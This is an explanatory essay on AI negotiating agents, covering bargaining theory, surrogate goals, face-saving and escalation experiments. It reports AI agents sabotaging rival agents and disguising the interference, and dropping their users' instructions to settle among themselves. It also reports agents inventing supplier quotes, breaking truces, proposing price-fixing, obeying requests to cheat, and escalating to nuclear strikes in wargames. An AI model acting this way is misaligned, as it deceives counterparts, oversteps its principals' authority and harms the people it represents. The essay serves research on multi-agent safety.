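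On price, the sellers gave in, which contradicts that reading. GPT-4o-mini's supposedly rigid sellers typically sold for $225,000, the lowest price they could accept, and GPT-4.1-mini's supposedly compliant buyers typically paid $225,000, the best price they could hope for. Several models also revealed their limits early when selling, despite instructions not to. The index measures how evenly a negotiator spaces its concessions, not how large they are. A buyer that opens at $225,000 and raises its offer by a few dollars a round scores near zero, although it has given up almost nothing.

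In some versions of the exercise, the researchers changed each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. A sensible seller holds out when another buyer is waiting and gives way when it must sell by Friday. With the details of the house in the prompt, however, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in both cases. Agents like these don't become more flexible when losing the deal would hurt the people they represent.

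All four models are now outdated, and newer ones do better. In the supply-contract experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nearly all talks ended in agreement. Flagship models held out for longer than the weakest models (an average of 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75) and realised more of the possible profit (98.9%, compared with 91.0%). *TERMS-Bench* ran 13 AI negotiators through 1,800 price negotiations each, against simulated opponents that included an aggressive type. The leading models closed almost every possible deal but differed in how much of the gain they captured.

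Accepting a bad deal may now be a more common mistake than refusing a good one. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI negotiators accepted contracts that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. They also often turned down a proposal that was better for them than the one they eventually signed. Negotiations can still end without a deal, as the failed talks in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale showed.

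High agreement rates are weak evidence about the danger in the camera sale, because in the supply-contract study and *TERMS-Bench*, researchers gave each agent accurate figures for its own side, and principals had no opportunity to exaggerate. Real principals can exaggerate, and compliant opponents give them a reason to. If principals also choose rigid agents, as Smithline and colleagues' results give them reason to, those agents will increasingly negotiate with each other. An experiment could test this by letting people choose the limit they give their agent, paying them according to the result, and repeating the process until they had learned what works.

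### Making every outcome better without choosing one

If the buyer and seller of the camera foresee the danger, they could agree in advance to tell the truth and take $20 each. But a buyer who thinks a bluff will work expects $32.50 and won't settle for $20, and the seller may be equally confident. Each also has a reason to pretend to be that confident.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way around this kind of disagreement. The parties replace the original game with one that their delegates should play in the same way. Every outcome of the new game is at least as good for both parties as the corresponding outcome of the original, and some outcome is better for at least one of them. The parties can make this change without agreeing on who would have won the original game.

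*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a game of Chicken. Each pair of numbers gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
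| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the replacement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best against any given choice by the other player, so a delegate with good reason to dare in the original game has the same reason in the replacement.

The additional points come from player 2's option to "concede", which gives player 1 eight points and player 2 nothing. A rational player 2 would not normally choose it, because swerving is always better for player 2, but its total of 8 is higher than the total of any outcome in the original game in the table.

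Before play begins, the two sides sign a binding agreement that specifies what happens for each combination of tokens their delegates might choose. One token stands for "dare" and the other for "swerve". If only player 1's delegate picks the "dare" token, player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over three of the eight points, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both delegates pick "dare", a lottery decides between a real collision, with a probability of 5/12, and both swerving, so each player averages −2 instead of −9.

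Neither player has to predict how the game would have gone. A player who was certain of winning still gets 5, a player who would have backed down gets 3 instead of 1, and a collision does less damage on average.

This method assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. The parties must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement.

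The camera sale is a harder case because all three possible deals share out the full $40, so nobody's payoff from a deal can rise without someone else's falling. Under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, payments between the buyer and seller therefore can't produce a safe Pareto improvement. Reducing the losses from a deadlock while leaving the deals unchanged would change the parties' incentives and encourage bluffing, just as the expensive consultations with principals did.

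The buyer and seller can recover the expected loss from bluffing by bringing in an outside investor. They agree that if both bluff, the camera will still change hands but the investor will receive the entire $40 gain. The investor pays for this right in advance. If each side bluffs 62.5% of the time, both bluff 39% of the time, so the right is worth 39% of $40, or about $15.60, which the buyer and seller share. Their agents' incentives stay the same, because a double bluff still brings the buyer and seller nothing beyond the investor's advance payment. The payment raises their expected joint gain from $24.40 to the full $40.

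The investor profits when both sides bluff, so the scheme requires that the investor have no influence over the talks. The buyer and seller must not raise the price of the right by promising to bluff. The price must also not change what they expect of each other, which they could ensure by keeping it hidden in escrow until the talks end. In a real sale, the investor would also have to know that the gain is $40, so the parties would have to reveal the limits they were trying to hide, though perhaps only to a trusted intermediary.

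The same game may also have many safe Pareto improvements, and the parties have to choose one. A player who expects to lose will prefer an improvement that helps losers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on randomly generated games, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made improvements available substantially more often, but tended to make the choice between them harder, because the parties could now argue about who should pay whom. That argument would be over how to share an improvement, and if they couldn't settle it, they could still play the original game.

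A more theoretical objection is that the original proposal was meant for principals who assign no probabilities to how their delegates will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to principals who do assign them. It uses delegates that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their first choices would lead to a bad outcome. Software can do this more easily than human lawyers can, but ordinary AI negotiators don't show their instructions to the other side.

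### Threats against something nobody minds losing

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements that deals with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has delegated some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

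Bob can prepare for this by giving his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money, which the agent must weigh exactly as heavily as preventing her from spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice then loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead, since this costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

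Bob could instead order his agent never to give in to threats. That would be the kind of commitment Schelling described, and it could end badly if Alice had already committed to carrying out her threat. A surrogate goal doesn't change Alice's bargaining position, and Bob doesn't have to work out how strong it is.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burning money, and she has good reason to doubt it, because once she switches to the harmless threat, Bob would be better off if his agent ignored her. She may also see no reason to switch, since both threats work equally well. Bob could encourage her by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the real threat. But if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement and threatens the advertisements anyway, the agent will resist more than Bob would otherwise have wanted.

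Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money as they would to a normal threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The agent could give in or refuse. They tried explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt, training a model on examples, and using a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a fresh copy of the model rewrites it as the equivalent normal threat, and another fresh copy responds to the rewritten version without seeing the harmless original.

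Training and the three-step procedure both produced responses close to the models' responses to normal threats. The simple prompt did much worse. It also had more side effects than the three-step procedure, which changed behaviour by only about 1–5% when money was burning but nobody had made a threat. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better.

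The failure of the simple prompt casts doubt on the wider theory's assumption that delegates play strategically equivalent games in the same way. These models responded differently to two threats that their instructions told them to treat as equal. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to make the models behave more sensibly before they could test surrogate goals.

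Nobody in these experiments played Alice, so they don't show whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat. She might also make more threats than before. In one scenario, a company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant. Spreading rumours could get the company sued, but burning its own money probably wouldn't, so threatening to burn money may be safer even if it costs the same amount. If the restaurant's agent refuses and the company burns the money, the restaurant keeps its reputation but the two sides still have no deal.

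## What happens to face-saving when machines do the talking?

People often refuse a settlement because accepting it would be humiliating, a reason that tables of payoffs leave out. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the positive image of themselves that people present in an encounter and expect others to respect. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later built a theory of politeness on this idea. They distinguished the wish for approval from the wish to be left alone, and explained much polite wording as a way to soften threats to either. Negotiators often threaten both. Calling a shopkeeper a fraud threatens the wish for approval, and demanding payment by Friday threatens the wish to be left alone, even when the debt is real.

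In 1968 the psychologist Bert Brown ran a bargaining experiment to test what people would give up to restore lost face. A scripted opponent systematically exploited the participants. An audience then told some of them they had looked foolish and weak, and told others they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and retaliated more severely, even though it cost them money. The opponent had exploited both groups alike, so the difference came from the humiliation and not from the losses.

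In later experiments, threats that most people obeyed were far less effective against people with a strong need to save face, who may have taken the threats as personal attacks.

### How people concede without humiliation

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of online role-played disputes over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller believed it was the right one and that all sales were final. The researchers told each side that the other had posted a bad review. The two could bargain over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise. Each participant first divided 100 points among the things they wanted. A settlement paid up to $3, depending on how many of those points the participant secured, and walking away paid $0.70.

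In one of these disputes, the buyer began by asking the seller to remove the bad review. After an exchange of accusations, the seller offered to remove it if the buyer's review came down too. But the same message accused the buyer of lying, ruled out an apology and ended with an ultimatum. The buyer swore at the seller, and they failed to reach a deal.

Negotiators can make such an offer easier to accept by trading concessions, so that neither side seems to have surrendered. The seller tried this, but the ultimatum spoiled the effect. They can also choose vague wording. If both sign a statement that "there was confusion about the listing", the buyer can still think the seller lied, and the seller can still think the buyer misread the page. An apology can restore someone's standing without costing any money. A seller can blame a third party, for example by saying that the payment company insists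 on a refund. In private, a seller can give way without worrying about what other customers will demand.

Apologies show how much saving face can differ from maximising payoff. Participants could earn points for receiving an apology but lost none for making one. A seller who cared only about the bonus would have apologised in the first message and asked for something in return.

### An agent with no pride to defend

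An AI negotiator could send the first message without embarrassment. It can ignore an insult, concede first, and make the same offer five times in different words. The people it represents can also blame it for the result. A seller can tell other customers that the software gave the refund, and the buyer can tell their family that the software settled for half.

Human intermediaries already absorb blame in this way. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) cites evidence that consumers get less angry about a steep rise in a drug's price when the manufacturer acts through another company. This is also a danger, because a company that expects less anger has less reason to limit price rises.

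An apology from an agent may mean much less than one from its principal. The buyer wants the seller to admit having done wrong, and the agent can say sorry without the seller admitting anything. Claude agents apologised to one another after sabotage in Anthropic's experiments, but a buyer might find an agent's apology more irritating than silence. The agents could instead agree on the wording of an apology for the seller to send personally.

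Agents also leave a complete written record. People who argue in a corridor can later forget a harsh remark, or pretend to, but a principal can reread an agent's harsh remark a year later and forward it to a lawyer. Software can also turn vague wording into a definite claim when it summarises a message. Suppose the seller's agent writes that the listing "may have been unclear", and the buyer's agent reports that the seller has admitted to misleading customers. The buyer now has a reason to demand a full refund, and the seller has a reason to avoid conciliatory wording in future. Agents could show their principals only the proposed terms, but then the principals couldn't check how their agents had behaved.

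The principals also lose contact with each other. According to Hale and colleagues, people's feelings about a settlement predict their later negotiating decisions better than its economic value does. In the jersey disputes, the emotions in the messages accounted for almost half of the variation in how participants felt about the process and about each other. Two business partners who settle through agents avoid the insults, but neither hears the other calm down or admit to overreacting, so they may divide the money fairly and still not be on speaking terms.

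### Writing pride into the instructions

People who negotiate through an agent still have pride, even though the agent has none. De Melo and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's choices change when they set up an agent in advance. The agents were simple programs that followed their owners' choices, so any difference came from the people and not from a model's behavior.

In the first two experiments, participants played two games that involved dividing 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. In the impunity game, a player who rejects the offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. The first experiment studied proposers, and the second studied how people responded to an offer of only two or three tickets. The third repeated the second with an extra group, and in the fourth,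 participants negotiated over a consignment of phones.

| | Acting directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Accepted an unfair offer (second experiment) | 62% | 39% |
| Accepted an unfair offer (third experiment) | 60% | 45% |
| Reached a deal with a tough buyer of phones | 44% | 23% |

People were more generous when they programmed an agent, but also less willing to accept unfair offers. De Melo and colleagues call both of these fairness. They suggest that someone who has to plan for every possible offer looks for a consistent rule and finds one in social norms, whereas someone facing a single offer just responds to it. The extra group in the third experiment supports this. Its members had no agent but stated in advance how they would answer each possible offer, and they accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, almost exactly as often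 as the people with agents.

In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch describe what appears to be the first of these experiments and suggest that people program agents fairly to protect their reputations. In the 2018 paper, they consider this unlikely because the participants were anonymous and met each opponent only once.

The impunity game comes close to isolating pride, because turning down an offer of two tickets punishes nobody and leaves the person who refuses with nothing. People still turned down about 31% of such offers in the second experiment, and having an agent made them more likely to refuse. As in Brown's experiment, they gave something up because accepting it would have been demeaning. Having an agent seems to have strengthened that motive.

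In the phone negotiation, a scripted buyer never offered the seller more than about a fifth of the 760 points available. By the end, people who bargained directly had lowered their demands to an average of 307 points, while agents were still asking for 484. Holding out might make sense for a seller who will meet the same buyer every month, but here it cost sellers money because they earned nothing if the negotiation failed. Planning ahead may therefore help two fair-minded principals settle but still produce a deadlock when one side is greedy.

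In the first experiment, people also offered less to someone else's agent (6.34 tickets) than to a person (7.27). If the effects of programming an agent (0.83 tickets more) and facing one (0.93 fewer) add up, two people who both use agents would treat each other about as generously as two people dealing directly.

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) extended the main result to driverless cars in a larger study of 1,225 people, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. People programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. Gratch says in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected people to become more selfish, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested they would. The team thinks quick selfish rewards stand out less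 when people decide in advance. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports the same pattern in a later driving experiment.

### What changes with language models

People usually tell a language model what they want and let it decide how to respond to each offer. This may remove the advance planning that made de Melo and colleagues' participants fairer. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of the instructions affects honesty. Participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

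The dial let people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. That fits de Melo and colleagues' explanation, since a person who writes out every response has to see what they are asking for. The fall from 95% to 75% does not, because those participants also had to spell everything out. Perhaps people apply fairness norms more readily when another player receives the other share, as in the ultimatum game, whereas nobody else in the experiment lost money when a participant lied about a die.

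In a further study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. But the language models obeyed the great majority of requests for full cheating, whereas about half of the human agents refused, even though they earned more by complying. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

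Vague instructions to an AI negotiator may protect the self-image of the person it represents but damage that person's relationship with the other side. Suppose a seller tells an agent to get the best result it can, and the agent invents a rival buyer. When the real buyer finds out and calls the seller a liar, the seller, who never asked for a lie, feels falsely accused. Both now have a grievance, and the seller finds it harder to apologize because they don't feel responsible.

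The other side may also react badly to the use of an agent, however the agent behaves. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had people play five short games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the winnings. When participants knew that ChatGPT was deciding, 62% trusted the other side, compared with 74% when a person decided. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and ultimatum offers fell by about 6%. Personalising ChatGPT to match the other player's preferences did not help.

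The experiment gives little support to the explanation that people feel insulted when someone sends a machine to deal with them. If they did, participants should have been less considerate towards someone who had chosen to delegate than towards someone whose decision was handed to ChatGPT at random, but the difference was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants also rated open delegation as broadly appropriate. However, they considered the AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when it was making the decisions.

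The drop disappeared when participants couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT. That gives a principal a reason to hide the agent, and people did delegate slightly more often when the other side would not know (41% of the time versus 38%). In a real dispute, the other side's later discovery of the hidden agent could cause a new quarrel.

Two other experiments suggest more honest ways to win goodwill. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people cared substantially more about a machine partner's payoff when they knew a human would receive it. The buyer's agent in the jersey dispute might therefore win goodwill by mentioning the nephew. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compared selfish, cooperative and fair agents in games with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents drew as much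 cooperation as people get from one another, even though they occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. An agent that always gives way apparently wins less cooperation than one that acts fairly.

### A lower offer after a concession

Language models can break the conventions of concession without any hostility. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $350 for a bicycle. The seller, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rejected this and proposed meeting in the middle at $375. The buyer thanked the seller for being flexible, then lowered its offer to $340. The models still reached a deal.

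A human seller would probably have expected the buyer to offer more than $350, as the buyer did in another example from the paper, which settled at $375. Dropping to $340 punishes the seller for conceding and suggests that the next concession will bring another cut. That gives the seller good reason to stop conceding, apart from any insult. Oh and colleagues judge that such moves would stall talks with a person, though they didn't test this. They saw the behaviour often in small models, so it may be rarer in current ones.

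The seller's indifference helped here, because two proud people might have lost the sale. But developers who test agents only against other models could easily miss the habit until it appeared in front of a customer. Models do not ignore manners entirely, since some walked out on the ruthless agent in the MIT competition.

### Angry disputes are different

The buyer and seller of the bicycle were making a deal. They had no shared history, and each could look for another trading partner. People in a dispute have a relationship that has already gone wrong, and leaving the talks doesn't end the problem. Hale and colleagues argue that this makes disputants angrier and more entrenched, and changes the effect of anger. In deal-making, an angry buyer often seems to have reached a limit, so the seller concedes, whereas anger in a dispute tends to provoke more anger.

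About 18% of the jersey disputes ended without agreement, even though the participants were only playing a role and were offered a cash bonus for settling. In an earlier deal-making exercise about camping, 3.5% of the negotiations ended without agreement. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disputing.

Hale and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the anger in each message. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, sellers responded with anger and the buyers became angrier still. In those that settled, sellers did not return the anger and the buyers calmed down. Some of those buyers may have been easier to satisfy, so the pattern doesn't prove that a calm reply causes a settlement. But it does suggest that an AI negotiator could be most useful in writing the seller's first reply.

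The same collection could help test this. The researchers matched participants with GPT-4 if no human partner appeared within seven minutes, and 749 of the 4,061 participants had their dispute with it. The published analysis covers only the human pairs, so it does not show whether GPT-4 calmed people down. GPT-4 also played the other party itself, rather than representing a real person who might resent the outcome.

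Most of the high agreement rates for AI negotiators come from deal-making, such as supply contracts and job offers. These rates are a poor guide to what would happen if two former business partners sent agents to argue about who had cheated whom. The agents could ignore the accusations and divide the assets sensibly. But if both partners want an admission of fault more than the money, one agent may offer a generous payment and not recognize why the other side turns it down.

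### A text neither side wrote

People often distrust a proposal because their opponent made it, and accepting it can look like giving in. A neutral mediator can remove both problems by writing the proposal instead. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators drafted a text, asked Egypt and Israel to criticise it, and revised it more than twenty times over 13 days. Neither country had to accept the other's terms, because the text was American.

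An AI mediator could do the same in a dispute over a $50 jersey. It would ask each side in private what mattered most. Suppose the buyer assigns 40 points to a refund, 30 to an apology, 20 to removing the seller's review and 10 to keeping their own. The seller assigns 50 points to removing the buyer's review, 30 to refusing a refund, and 10 each to receiving an apology and keeping their own review. The mediator then drafts a settlement with half the refund, removal of both reviews, and a sentence saying the seller regrets the confusion.

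Under the scoring in KODIS, these terms, which include a half refund and a sentence of regret, give the buyer 70 points and the seller 65, or $2.10 and $1.95. Each would get $0.70 by walking away. If the buyer had proposed the terms, the seller might have read the sentence of regret as a demand for a confession. If the seller had proposed them, the buyer might have wondered why the refund wasn't full. When a mediator proposes them, both can say they accepted a reasonable recommendation.

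A mediator should ask for criticism before it asks anyone to agree, since pointing out a flaw in a draft concedes nothing. At the end it can collect a private yes or no from each side and announce only whether both said yes. A seller who refuses never learns whether the buyer would have accepted, so the buyer can say yes without looking weak. Two AI negotiators could go through dozens of drafts this way in a few minutes and show the people they represent only the last one.

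Both sides have to believe that the mediator is neutral, which may be difficult if the seller's marketplace runs it. The results of Dvorak and colleagues suggest that some people would also trust it less simply because it is an AI. A sycophantic model could agree with each side in the private sessions, leaving both more certain that they are right.

Expecting even a trusted mediator may change how people bargain before it steps in. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, had people bargain while expecting a mediator, an arbitrator, a third party who would choose between their proposals, or no third party. People with a strong need to save face were more conciliatory when they expected no third party. Perhaps those who expected one held back concessions that they could later blame on it. A marketplace that promised AI mediation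 in every dispute might therefore discourage buyers and sellers who worry about losing face from settling by themselves. It could mention the mediator only once talks had stalled, but regular customers would soon learn to wait for it.

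## Do AI agents escalate when they can act as well as talk?

An AI negotiator that can only send messages can do limited damage, because if the talks fail, each side falls back on whatever it could get without a deal. An agent that can also cancel orders, withhold payments or lock a shared account can leave both sides worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

The two shopkeepers would each get 70 points from their best trade and 20 from an impasse. Suppose each one's agent can also lock the other side out of the shop's accounts during the talks. If only one agent does this, its principal gets 60 points and the other shopkeeper gets none. If both do it, the business stalls and each shopkeeper gets 10.

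| | Party 2's agent waits | Party 2's agent locks |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1's agent waits | 70 each | Party 1: 0, party 2: 60 |
| Party 1's agent locks | Party 1: 60, party 2: 0 | 10 each |

Neither agent has a reason to attack a peaceful opponent, because 70 is more than 60. But waiting is risky if the other side might move first. If q is the probability that party 2's agent will lock the accounts, party 1 can expect:

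points from waiting = 70(1 − q)

points from locking = 60(1 − q) + 10q = 60 − 50q

Locking is better once q exceeds 50%.

An accident can push q past that point. Party 1's agent might begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that the other side is planning a lockout. Then one morning it can't log in. If a hostile agent would cause such a failure 90% of the time, and ordinary faults would cause one 10% of the time, the probability that the other side is hostile becomes:

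(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

So party 1's agent locks the accounts. Party 2's agent, which had nothing to do with the failed login, now faces a real attack and locks them too. The shopkeepers lose 120 of their 140 points because of a computer fault, although both agents preferred peace and neither made an arithmetic error.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

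Anthropic tested something close to this in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three agents running on the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, though each was doing what its user had asked. The agents began to shut down one another's work, block one another's access and disguise their interference, sometimes as another agent's. In many episodes, their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

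Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. In the fourth kind, the agents never reached a settlement.

Episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or not at all. According to Hyrax, a website that covered the experiment, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. In many of these truces, agents apologised, cleaned up the damage they had done, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

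Anthropic suspects that the difference depends partly on whether a model considers how others will react. In the shopkeepers example, the agent that locked the accounts expected 60 points if the other side turned out to be innocent. Had it foreseen that even an innocent agent would retaliate, it would have expected only 10 points from locking in either case. Waiting would then have been better unless the probability of hostility was above 6/7, or about 86%, so an agent that was 69% sure of hostility would have waited.

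The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, and Anthropic counts those episodes as truces. Most of the episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but agents can do a lot of harm in that time. Like an agreement rate, a truce rate leaves out the damage done beforehand. Anthropic also warns that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful action sooner and are not necessarily better at coordinating.

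A truce that follows a lockout may also differ from one that the parties reach as equals. An agent that has already shut the others out can be generous at little risk, and the others have little choice but to accept its terms. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent that locked the others out first tended to get the terms it wanted.

### Peace at the users' expense

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed that each would build its version of the program, they would measure which ran best, and the winner would take over the shared machine. The losers kept to the agreement, which meant giving up their own users' instructions.

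The agents ended their fight with a speed contest, which is a reasonable and neutral way to choose between three versions of a program. But the choice wasn't theirs to make. If one user needed a particular language because nobody on the team could maintain the others, speed was irrelevant, and that user lost something important without being told. The agents reduced the conflict between themselves by abandoning their users' instructions, which is the opposite of exaggerated loyalty, and may have created a new conflict for those users.

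The contest still left room for bargaining. The agent working in the programming language Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win on speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to look as if it were "metric shopping". A human negotiator would recognise the tactic, since a firm that expects to win on price will propose that price should decide. The other side's agent needs to know its principal well enough to object.

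The agents could have kept the contest and still respected their users by treating its result as a recommendation. Three people would then each have received one message with the measurements and a request for approval.

Anthropic's experiment has no human comparison. Three human engineers who kept finding their work undone might also have suspected sabotage, but they would probably have asked around the office before retaliating. The experiment also began with a conflict, so we can't learn from it how often agents will receive incompatible instructions. It isn't clear whether Mythos 5 learned to make peace because it is more capable or because Anthropic trained it to cooperate. If training was the reason, the next model, perhaps from another company, might not do the same.

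Using the same model on both sides does not prevent escalation. All three agents in each fight were copies of one another. In another Anthropic test, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

Agents can also damage a shared resource without hostility. When Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent receiving those requests could easily have mistaken them for an attack.

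### Truces that did not last

Agents that run rival businesses have a reason to keep fighting, unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiment, which had none once they understood the problem. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, and scores them only on their final bank balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a competitive version in which several models sell in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026 the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran which machine.

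Three models took part in the round of 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 when it ran the business without rivals. Some of that gap arises because three machines shared the same customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of fighting.

The agents repeatedly agreed to stop undercutting one another and then broke the agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on Andon Labs' post, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six runs.

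These are counts rather than rates, and Opus 5 may have broken more truces because it joined many more than the others. It is also hard to call a broken price truce a bad outcome overall, since customers gain when collusion fails. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing might violate American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Still, a habit of breaking truces is a serious problem in a negotiator. Two suppliers who have agreed to stop a price war need to know that the agreement will hold next week, and an agent whose only goal is this year's balance has little reason to honour it once undercutting is more profitable.

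General honesty ratings don't seem to predict whether an agent will escalate when it can act. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced on 25 July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. The record is also uneven from one model to the next. Two months earlier, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors did but performed worse. A principal who chose an agent by its profits would have passed over Opus 4.8, even though it behaved better.

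### Early wargames

Much of the evidence about agents that can both talk and attack comes from simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents, all running on the same model, each run an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day an agent could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions, from signing a trade agreement to launching a nuclear strike.

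Rivera and colleagues scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 28 for violence to 60 for nuclear use. A nation that de-escalates three times in a day scores −6, while one that de-escalates twice and attacks once scores 24. Even rare violence therefore raises a nation's score sharply, which is appropriate when a single attack could start a war.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the 14 days. They escalated even in a neutral scenario, where the nations had conflicting goals but no invasion or cyberattack to react to. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces, though they could have disarmed, which the simulation rewarded with greater political stability. Escalation was often sudden, with some scores rising by more than half in a single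 turn.

The models with safety training rarely launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and GPT-3.5 launched about one per simulation in the neutral scenario. A version of GPT-4 without that training used nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models, but they didn't test human players in their own wargame. The five models they tested are now long out of date.

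### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more capable models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do, then chose their actual move without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side in a turn usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

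| Share of its games in which a model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or beyond | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of strategic threats. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including a ceasefire proposal and, at the mildest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of the eight. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

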